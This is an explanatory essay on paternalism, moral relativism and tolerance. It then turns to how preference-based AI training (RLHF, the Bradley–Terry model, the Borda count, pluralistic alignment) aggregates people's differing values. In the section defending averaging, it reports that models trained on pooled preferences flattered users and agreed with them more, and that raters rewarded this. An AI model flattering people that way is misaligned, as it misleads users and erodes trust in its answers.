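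Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that disability is "in no way a sub-optimal feature", though she allows that having a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense. We can take the blind woman seriously without accepting this view. She might say that she likes her life, or that blindness doesn't make people worse off. She is a very good judge of the first claim, especially since healthy people are bad at guessing how patients feel. The second claim is a comparison covering many other people, so her experience is important evidence but not decisive.

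Neither claim implies that her city can do without audible road crossings, because a person can be content and still have a right to cross the road safely. This suggests that Nussbaum can keep much of her argument about what governments owe people without saying that anyone is wrong about her own happiness.

### Mistakes of fact and differences in ends

Mara's love of solitude could still get her killed, even if it is entirely her own. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, and Mill's *On Liberty* is the classic argument against it. Mill thinks people usually care and know more about their own lives than anyone else does. When the public interferes in purely personal matters, he expects it to apply its own tastes and get the answer wrong.

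The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection to distributing resources by need. To treat people equally, an outside agency has to decide what each person needs, which gives it many opportunities to be mistaken or overbearing.

Mill allows some interference. His principle doesn't cover children, and he wouldn't enforce a contract in which a person sold himself into slavery. He imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, they should tell him so and let him decide.

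Mill's example shows the difference between correcting a mistake of fact and replacing a person's ends. If Mara doesn't know that the stove in the hut leaks carbon monoxide, Lena can hide the key until she has warned her. This serves Mara's own aims, because she wants to be alone and doesn't want to be poisoned. If Mara has studied the avalanche records and still wants to go, Lena can stop her only by replacing Mara's ranking of safety and silence with her own.

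It isn't always easy to tell a mistake of fact from a difference in ends. Mara may be able to recite the odds of an accident and still feel that it couldn't happen to her. One could call this a mistake of fact, since she might decide differently if she really took the odds in. But outsiders easily believe that anyone who really understood would agree with them. Lena should therefore ask herself what Mara would have to know for Lena to accept her decision. If Lena can't think of anything, she is objecting to Mara's ends.

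### Better off "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a mild form of paternalism that steers people without forbidding anything. The steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Lena could pack a radio with Mara's supplies and leave Mara free to take it out. If Mara had merely forgotten about radios, she would be grateful, and Lena wouldn't have imposed any values on her.

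The standard works less well when people's preferences are unstable, and worst when the steering itself changes them. Suppose a housing office puts newcomers in shared houses unless they ask for a flat, and a year later 80 out of 100 are glad it did. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 would have been glad if the office had put them all in flats. Then at least 60 of them would have approved of either policy, and their approval gives the office no reason to prefer one to the other. Elster's problem arises here too, although nobody is deprived or deceived.

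If the office counted only what people thought before a change, it could never help anyone acquire a taste they would later be glad of. Counting only what they thought afterwards would let a cult pass the test by winning over its recruits. Requiring approval at both times is safer, though it rules out some good changes and doesn't help with people who had no opinion to begin with. In such cases it is probably best to ask people to choose for themselves and make it easy for them to switch. Switching is very hard, though, when the home is a hut they can't leave before spring.

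### Whether relativism requires tolerance

Another reason Lena might leave Mara alone is that she thinks right and wrong are relative and she is in no position to impose her own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines tolerance in this debate as not interfering with actions based on moral judgments we reject, when reasoning hasn't resolved the disagreement or can't. Tolerance differs from indifference because the tolerant person still rejects those judgments.

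The argument from relativism to tolerance usually goes like this:

1. Moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of some group.
2. So no group's standards are correct for everybody.
3. So nobody should interfere with people who live by other standards.

The claim that outsiders shouldn't interfere is itself a moral judgment. If moral judgments are true only relative to a group's standards, this one isn't true for groups whose standards call for interference. A relativist could make tolerance the one duty that binds everyone, but would then have to explain why kindness, for example, doesn't bind everyone too.

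Objectivists are in a better position than relativists to defend a universal duty to tolerate. They can use the arguments of John Locke or John Stuart Mill, and can consistently believe that a practice is wrong and that outsiders shouldn't interfere with it.

David Wong tried to repair the argument in 1984 by adding a premise, the justification principle. The principle is roughly that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. This supports tolerance even without relativism, but if relativism is true, it rules out more interference. Suppose one society has a right to free speech and another restricts its press for the good of the community. An objectivist who believes in free speech may think that any rational person could come to see its importance, and so that interference is justifiable in principle. If relativism is true,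 the second society may have made no mistake of fact or logic, and the first can't give it a reason to change.

Wong took the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist needs some other reason to accept it. Even then, the argument applies only to societies that accept the principle. It is also unclear to whom the interference must be justified. If the elders in Lena's colleague's community lock up a daughter who wants to leave, Lena may be unable to justify a rescue to the elders, but they may also be unable to justify locking the daughter up to the daughter herself. If Lena accepts the principle and the elders don't, it restrains only Lena, unless she is allowed to count the daughter's view.

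In his later work, Wong argues that every adequate morality must include a value he calls accommodation. Serious moral disagreement is inevitable, and people who disagree still have to live together. They should therefore avoid coercion and try to learn from one another, compromise, and keep up their relationships. Accommodation would require more of Lena than tolerance does, since she couldn't simply let Mara go.

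Accommodation is easier to defend than the justification principle because it follows from a purpose Wong attributes to all moralities, which is to promote cooperation. That part of his theory isn't relativist, so an objectivist could accept the whole argument.

### Whether relativists are more tolerant

Relativism might make people more tolerant even if it gives them no reason to be, and Jesse Prinz counts this in its favour. In *Relativism or tolerance?* (2019), Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues developed separate questionnaires for relativism and tolerance and gave them to more than 3,200 people in nine samples. The traits overlapped but were distinct. Relativists tended to place less value on morality, whereas tolerance was strongly related to a broad range of liberal and conservative moral values.

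*You Can Agree, Disagree, or Not*, a summary by two of the researchers for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that 71 percent of those who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. So objectivists aren't necessarily intolerant. But the figure doesn't show how much relativism matters, because the summary doesn't give the matching percentage for relativists.

In *Should morality be abolished?* (Wright and Pölzler, 2021), participants sorted statements about such things as flag burning and assisted dying into personal, social, moral and factual matters. They then said whether only one side in a disagreement could be right, and whether they would befriend, debate, shame or shun people on the other side. They were less tolerant of disagreement about moral issues than about social conventions, but only when they treated the moral issue as objective. Otherwise, they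 were about equally tolerant of both.

Conviction, or how strongly people hold their view, seems to explain much of the link. The figures below are in standard deviations. For example, people in the first study who were one standard deviation more objectivist scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on conviction.

| Link | Study 1 (159 people) | Study 2 (251 people) |
|---|---|---|
| From objectivism to conviction | 0.47 | 0.29 |
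| From conviction to intolerance | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| From objectivism to intolerance directly | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Total from objectivism to intolerance | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The total is the product of the first two links plus the direct link. It is moderate and nearly the same in both studies, although the split between the indirect and direct parts differs. In a third study, with 100 people, humility correlated at −0.32 with intolerance. Humble people were less inclined to shun or punish those who disagreed with them, even on issues they considered objective, so objectivists may be able to become more tolerant without changing their theory of morality.

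Wright and Pölzler measured everything at one time and assumed the direction of each link in their model. People who already feel strongly about an issue may call it objective for that reason. The results also depend on which issues were chosen. Participants in the first study treated selling children on the internet as objective most often, at 62 percent, compared with 18 percent for helping terminally ill patients die. Nobody should want people to be more tolerant of selling children, so some of the "intolerance" in these results is good judgment about worse acts.

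Tolerance might also lead people to express relativism. In experiments reported in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and objectivists as more morally serious. Someone who wants to get on with people who disagree with her may therefore say that both sides can be right. The evidence for this is mixed, because telling participants that they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them did not affect their answers.

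Experiments that change how people think about morality are better evidence of cause and effect. Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, found in four studies that people were more tolerant of dissenters, and no more likely to behave immorally, when they saw moral issues presented as practical problems instead of abstract beliefs. They also considered morality less universal, but that may not be why they were more tolerant. The framing may, for instance, have made them look for solutions.

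People can also tolerate what they continue to condemn. Zitzmann, Loreth and colleagues (2021), in *Does Respect Foster Tolerance?*, combined data from a large research project and found that respecting a disapproved group as equals predicted tolerance towards it, with an average coefficient of 0.25 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.34). This finding too is mostly correlational, but it fits Lena's situation better than relativism does, because she can think Mara is being foolish and still regard the decision as Mara's.

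### What Lena may do about the winter

The four positions give Lena different grounds for judging Mara's plan, and most of them leave it partly open whether she may interfere.

| Position | When Lena may judge the plan bad | What she may tell Mara | When she may interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism about needs | If it threatens Mara's health or her ability to choose | That she needs a radio, even if she doesn't want one | Perhaps to prevent serious harm, if this outweighs Mara's claim to decide |
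| Moral relativism | If it breaks Lena's code or Mara's, depending on the version | Which code it breaks, and why Mara should care | If the relevant code allows it; for Wong in 1984, only if she could justify it to Mara |
| Perspectivism | If it weakens a person like Mara, after allowing for Lena's own love of company | That her values may not suit her | No general rule, but not to make Mara live like Tomas |
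| Subjectivism about welfare | If Mara's own informed preferences count against it | That she has the facts wrong, or won't enjoy it | No general rule |

Subjectivism concerns what is good for Mara, not who gets to decide, so it does not by itself support Mill's position. If Lena could predict Mara's informed preferences better than Mara could, forcing her to stay might give Mara more of what she wants. To rule this out, a subjectivist has to add that Lena is probably wrong about Mara, or that people have a right to make their own mistakes. A universalist can add the same claims. Doyal and Gough also list autonomy as a basic need, so locking Mara in for the sake of her health would reduce her autonomy to protect another basic need.

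Lena also controls the money, and refusing to pay for something is different from forbidding it. She can fund the supper because Tomas would gain more from it, without passing judgment on solitude. She could also agree to pay for the hut only if Mara takes a radio. This is fairly weak pressure if Mara can afford to go anyway, but it is close to an order if she has no other money.

The condition may not even be paternalistic, because if Mara falls ill and can't call for help, her friends may send a rescue party up the mountain in a storm to find out whether she is alive. Mill's principle lets Lena act to protect the rescuers. But if Lena would insist on the radio even where no rescuer could reach the hut, she is doing it for Mara's own good and should admit it.

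## What happens when an AI system is trained on the average of differing people

Lena knows whose winter she is paying for, but a company that trains a chatbot usually pools many people's judgments and ignores who made which. Suppose 60 percent of those people are a bit like Tomas and 40 percent are very like Mara. When somebody asks the chatbot how to spend the winter, it isn't obvious who the answer will suit.

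### From choices to a score

Preference-based training adjusts an AI model with people's choices between pairs of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Developers have the model write several answers to each of many questions, and people known as raters choose between pairs of them.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, and the fitting makes the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.
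3. Developers adjust the AI model so that its answers score well, usually without moving it far from its original behaviour.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 50,000 to 100,000 questions and three raters for each pair of answers. It also recommends discarding any pair on which fewer than 70 percent of raters agree. Two out of three is only 67 percent, so only unanimous pairs survive. If people are split 60 to 40 on a pair, three random raters will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, and 77 percent of those verdicts will favour the majority's answer, so discarding the rest can make a 60–40 split look like 77–23.

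To fit the reward model, developers generally use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. It predicts that people will choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73 percent of the time if A is one point ahead, and 95 percent of the time if A is three points ahead.

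The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares a single scale of quality, so it treats disagreement as random error in reading that scale. If Mara always picks the answer about the hut and Tomas always picks the one about the shared house, the two answers get equal scores, as they would if neither had a preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters differ, the formula also assumes a particular way of combining their preferences.

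### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60 percent of users get a utility of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the other 40 percent get 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average utility of A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, and that of B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Training would then favour A, even though it gives people about half as much utility on average as B.

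*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Poorer students may therefore not find out how they could afford college.

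These averages assume that we can compare different people's utilities. If 100 users all get A instead of B, 60 of them gain 0.1 each (6 in total) and 40 lose 1 each (40 in total). A would be better only if one of the majority's units were worth more than about 6.7 of the minority's. This is the same problem as Lena's *k*. In the Pell Grant case we can compare people on other grounds, since being able to afford college surely matters more than skipping a paragraph.

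Real raters are inconsistent, which can help the minority. Suppose a 60 percent majority barely prefer A and pick it only 70 percent of the time, while the minority always pick B. A then wins just 42 percent of comparisons, and B gets the higher score. A scores higher only if the majority pick it more than five times in six. So how consistently people choose carries some information about how much they care. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between answers after three days. They favoured the same answer 74 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59 percent of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that weaker preferences are less consistent.

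### How a third answer can change the winner

Now suppose there are three answers. Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses consistently, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. The table shows the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
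| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B gets the highest best-fitting score, about 0.3 points above A's. That gap implies that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do. If the developers remove C, which nobody ranked first, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If raters differ and compare all pairs equally often, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. With 100 voters, B gets 140 points and A gets 120. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored a similar link in 2014 but did not consider hidden differences between raters.

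B isn't clearly the wrong answer, because 40 percent of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", since it favours answers that few people rank low. Many people would prefer such a rule to majority rule. Letting the winner depend on whether somebody included C is harder to justify. Lena had the same problem with the choir and the dance class, and Arrow's theorem implies that any rule that avoids it has some other fault.

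The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, A still has 1.2 wins, but B falls to 0.8 and C rises to 1.0, so A gets the highest score. Paid raters probably don't care enough to try this, but an organised group of users might if they knew their feedback would train the model.

Raters may also differ because they apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 4 percent of the prompts, compared with 52 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25 percent for a model trained on both. The raters who judged harmlessness would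 presumably not have accepted 25 percent as a fair compromise.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that if a reward model has to score answers by a weighted sum of their features, the best-fitting scores can put answer B above answer A even when everybody prefers A. The Borda count never does this, so the restriction to weighted sums causes the failure.

### How much the average user can lose

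Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) later measured how much average utility can be lost as a result. They say that RLHF optimises for a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everybody's choices. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. When A beats B in the example with two answers, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

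Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula of their own. A number *β* measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

The paper's only guarantee for RLHF is that distortion is at most *D*², and this holds only if developers don't limit how far training can move the model.

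| *β* | How often people pick an answer that is better by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The following case shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose *β* is 5, and 20 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The remaining 80 percent get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always choose A, and the majority choose it 38 percent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so developers can't tell from the results which answer is A, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

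They could find out more by asking each person several times, because the same people would keep choosing A. But they often have little data on each person. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list.

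In practice, developers limit how far training moves the model. With this limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, and it is unbounded under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that seeks a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average. It achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the limit.

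These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss directly using people's ratings of four coffees. When everyone got the same mixture of coffees, chosen by Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best mixture for that group would have given it 28 percent more utility.

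The bounds also depend on giving everyone the same *β*, which assumes that two people who hesitate equally have equally much at stake. If Mara is decisive by temperament and Tomas hesitates over everything, Mara will seem to care more than he does. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target of training, but the theorem doesn't determine how to weigh one person's units against another's. Using a shared *β* assumes a particular weighting, which is as much a value judgment as Lena's rule of giving everyone's scores the same range.

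### Whether raters want different answers

Averaging matters mainly because people want different answers from AI systems. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models they talked to. Developers have since replaced those models, but the disagreements are still informative. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation was probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed about the top ten. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others.

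It also mattered who chose the model. When 100 white Americans chose it for everybody, average ratings across the whole American sample tended to be higher than when a representative group of 100 chose it. But non-white participants were worse off, which couldn't be seen from the overall average.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday questions. Usually, two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. People within each country differed widely. The 21 models tested nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression, at least in English. These answers matched only 41 percent of people's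 preferences. The researchers picked three of the four answers to differ in values, so people probably disagree less about the answers they usually see.

Raters also can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want it to mention their faith, but if all the candidate answers are secular, the rater's choice won't reveal this. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. When they asked the model for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60 percent. They used the second method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. PRISM had only one person per prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people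 disagree about the same answers.

Only some disagreement is noise. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who compared pairs of stories agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The researchers modelled each reader's choices, compared the readers' comments, and concluded that the readers weighted qualities such as clarity and emotional immediacy differently and were not simply making mistakes.

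### The defence of averaging

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) compares training on averaged preferences to making one shoe size for everyone. Its diagram shows users in separate clusters, with the averaged model in the empty space between them. But Zhang and colleagues found a single peak near the balanced position, with many people on either side. If most people are near the average, a model trained on it would suit quite a lot of them. The finding isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices over many questions, so someone who strongly favoured tradition on half of them and secular reason on the other half would also look balanced.

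For many questions, people want the same thing. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters scored 300 AI answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. When everybody wants the same answer, such as the correct capital of France, averaging mostly removes careless errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent of one another. That condition fails in the Pell Grant case, because people differ far more about the grant than about most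 other advice.

The best evidence for averaging comes from a later experiment, *PRISM-X* (2026), by Kirk, Liu and colleagues. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model, and another was the same model after training on all participants' pooled preferences. A third had also learned from the individual participant's own ratings, and the fourth received a written description of the participant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the individually trained model 5.8 points above it. The pooled model therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain. (The written description made things worse.)

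Pooled training may do well partly because people with different preferences ask different questions, so a model can adapt to the question without knowing who asked it. Both trained models also wrote longer answers, which people tended to like. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the individually trained model's. The median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, so more data on each person might have increased the individually trained model's lead.

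Collecting enough data about a small group is expensive. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, how precisely developers can learn about a group depends on how many of its members they sample. If a group makes up 1 percent of users and developers recruit at random, they need 100 times as many people to learn about it as precisely as about the whole population. They can reduce the cost by recruiting from the group directly, but only if they already know which groups matter.

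Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to choose a single action, as Lena did when she could afford only one thing for Mara and Tomas to share. But they also show how an average can mislead anyone who checks the result. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group prefer A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences will still correctly predict that half of all users prefer A.

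Averaging can also protect standards that shouldn't vary with the user. A person's wish for a chatbot to confirm a false belief about vaccines is a poor reason to change the answer. Gârbacea partly agrees, and wants to keep safety rules the same for everyone while letting other things vary. But pooled preferences don't guarantee good standards. In PRISM-X, the trained models flattered people and agreed with them more than the untrained model did, and participants tended to rate models that did this more highly. Raters everywhere might like flattery, in which case averaging their preferences would reward it too.

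## Ways to build systems for people whose values differ

Governments had to serve people as different as Mara and Tomas long before chatbots existed. They have mostly relied on guaranteed minimums, individual choice, local rules and neutral procedures, and AI developers now use versions of all four. Governments have rarely tried to average people's preferences, since a law that made everyone spend half the week alone would suit neither Mara nor Tomas.

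### Older answers and what they assume

A guaranteed minimum, such as free emergency care, gives people certain things whatever they want from life. It fits universalism about needs, because officials can provide it without asking anyone about their ideals. A government can also leave choices to individuals, for example by paying benefits in cash so that each person decides what is worth buying. This fits subjectivism about welfare and Mill's case against paternalism.

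Relativists and objectivists can both defend having different rules for different groups. India, for example, applies different marriage and divorce laws to Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis. A relativist can say that each group then lives by the standards that hold for it, and an objectivist can say that the arrangement keeps the peace. Neutral procedures, such as elections and lotteries, require the least agreement about the good life, because people can accept a procedure while disagreeing about what it should produce. No institution obviously corresponds to perspectivism. The closest is probably the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 proposal for a society in which people set up communities with very different ways of life and move between them.

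All of these have weak points. Somebody has to set the minimum. People make mistakes when they choose, and their choices affect their neighbours. Local rules don't help a daughter who wants to leave the community of Lena's colleague unless some wider authority guarantees that she can. And with three or more options, the winner can depend on the voting rule.

Governments often set some minimums and prohibitions and let people choose the rest. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* recommends something similar for AI, with constraints that nobody may trade away and objectives that can be weighed differently for different users. The difficulty for both governments and developers is deciding which values should be constraints.

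### Three answers about car-free streets

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values, not one average person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims that a developer might have:

- An **Overton** pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
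- A **steerable** model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a single value.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as some population gives it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50 percent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep the current access. An Overton model would describe all three positions. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would reason from that priority and might recommend exemptions. A distributional model would recommend broad expansion to half of the people who asked, expansion with exemptions to 30 percent, and no change to 20 percent.

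Suppose every resident asks once, and the steerable model knows what each of them already thinks.

| Model | Residents who get their own view | Residents who get a different view |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 50% | 50% |
| Distributional | 38% | 62% |
| Steerable, set to each resident's view | 100% | 0% |
| Overton | 100% | 100% |

The 38 percent is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², because the distributional model picks its answer without regard to who is asking. Fewer residents would get an answer they agree with than if the model always gave the most common one. This doesn't matter to a planner who wants to try out a survey before paying for a real one, the kind of use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. But drawing answers at random would be an odd way to give advice, since two neighbours with the same problem could get opposite recommendations.

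The Overton model does best in the table, but it has to give long answers, and it describes three policies without choosing one. An AI agent that controls the barriers on the street has to either raise them or leave them down. A developer can build one system that pursues different aims in different tasks, but a single short answer often can't serve all three aims.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include any answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. If a developer required 25 percent of the population to accept an answer, the model could leave out the view of people who want no change. With a threshold of 1 percent, it might treat a fringe theory as a serious alternative to what the evidence supports, a risk they acknowledge.

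Under one proposed definition, an answer is correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An objectivist should be uneasy about the second test, because overwhelming majorities have been wrong about morality. Requiring agreement across backgrounds helps somewhat, since a poll on slavery would have to include the slaves.

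### Steering by named values

To steer a model, a developer needs some way of specifying a perspective. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, use a list of 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, several moral theories, and ideas such as honour and karma. Their method works as follows:

1. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the question.
2. A small language model writes a separate comment for each value. While it writes, the software shifts the numbers inside the model in a direction that makes its text express that value.
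3. Another language model uses the comments to write the final answer. It summarises all six for an Overton answer and uses only the relevant one for a steered answer. For a distributional answer, it combines the answers that the comments support into a set of percentages.

Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on VITAL, a collection of health dilemmas and survey questions. For Overton answers, they measured the share of each dilemma's relevant values that the answer covered. They compared VISPA with the unmodified model, with Ethos, which prompts a model to play several different people, and with other methods. They also tried VISPA with six values picked at random.

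| Model writing the final answer | Unmodified | Ethos | VISPA, random values | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 30.2% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 44.3% | 36.8% | 36.5% |

VISPA had the best coverage with five of the seven main models, and Ethos had the best with the two Qwen models. Random values produced nearly 80 percent of VISPA's gain with LLaMA3-8B, and a larger share with the other three models tested. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding six opinionated comments, whatever values they express. Choosing the values mattered more for matching people's survey answers. With LLaMA2-7B, the distance from the real answers was 0.18 with chosen values and 0.28 with random ones.

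One example shows why the choice might not improve coverage much. The dilemma is whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The benchmark lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law as relevant. VISPA picked benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, none of which clearly represents the environment or the rig's owner.

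Two volunteers also compared VISPA's and Ethos's answers to 100 dilemmas. They judged VISPA's more pluralistic in 55 percent of cases, less pluralistic in 15 percent, and equally pluralistic in the rest. The main tests used small or fairly old models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) studied whether and how strongly a model expresses a value. They prompted ten models to hold each of 32 values at four strengths, from strongly rejecting it to strongly valuing it. They then had another model rank each answer against reference texts, because models that scored texts directly often disagreed even about whether a text supported or opposed a value.

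Models differed a lot in how much prompts could change the values they expressed. Phi-4 and Claude 4 changed little, especially when Kim and colleagues told them to reject values such as benevolence, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 changed much more. Low steerability isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer may not want a model that readily rejects benevolence when told to.

Combining values was harder. When Kim and colleagues asked for five values at different strengths, the one with the highest setting dominated the answer, and instructions to reject a value mostly weakened it rather than removing it. Suppose Mara strongly values independence, slightly values family and tradition, and rejects conformity. A steered assistant might talk almost entirely about independence, which would give an exaggerated picture of her values.

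Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help predict the most common survey answers of 22 American demographic groups. They built each profile from 5 percent of the data. The main baseline was a prompt that named the group. Another baseline, Modular Pluralism, combines a main model with smaller ones, each trained on texts from a particular community.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | GLM-4 |
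|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | 56.6% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.3% | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Value profile | 59.1% | 55.7% | 59.1% |

The average gains over naming the group are modest, and accuracy fell for some groups. With Phi-4, accuracy rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent for religious groups but fell from 60.3 to 57.2 percent for regional groups. People in the same group also differ so much that even a perfect prediction of the group's most common answer would be a poor guide to what Mara wants.

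### Copying a population's answers

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at reproducing the spread of human opinion. The most direct remedy is to train a model on the percentage of people who give each answer. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a small Llama model and 1,506 American survey questions. If 54 percent of Americans call education spending a top priority, the training pushes the model to give that answer 54 percent of the time.

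Jo measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the model's answers match the public's. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards on questions the model hadn't seen. But adjusting only the model's overall confidence reduced it to 0.17, so perhaps half of the improvement came from better confidence and the rest from learning something about opinions.

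When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its creative abilities as a side effect. Developers may therefore do better to use separate models for simulating surveys and for creative writing.

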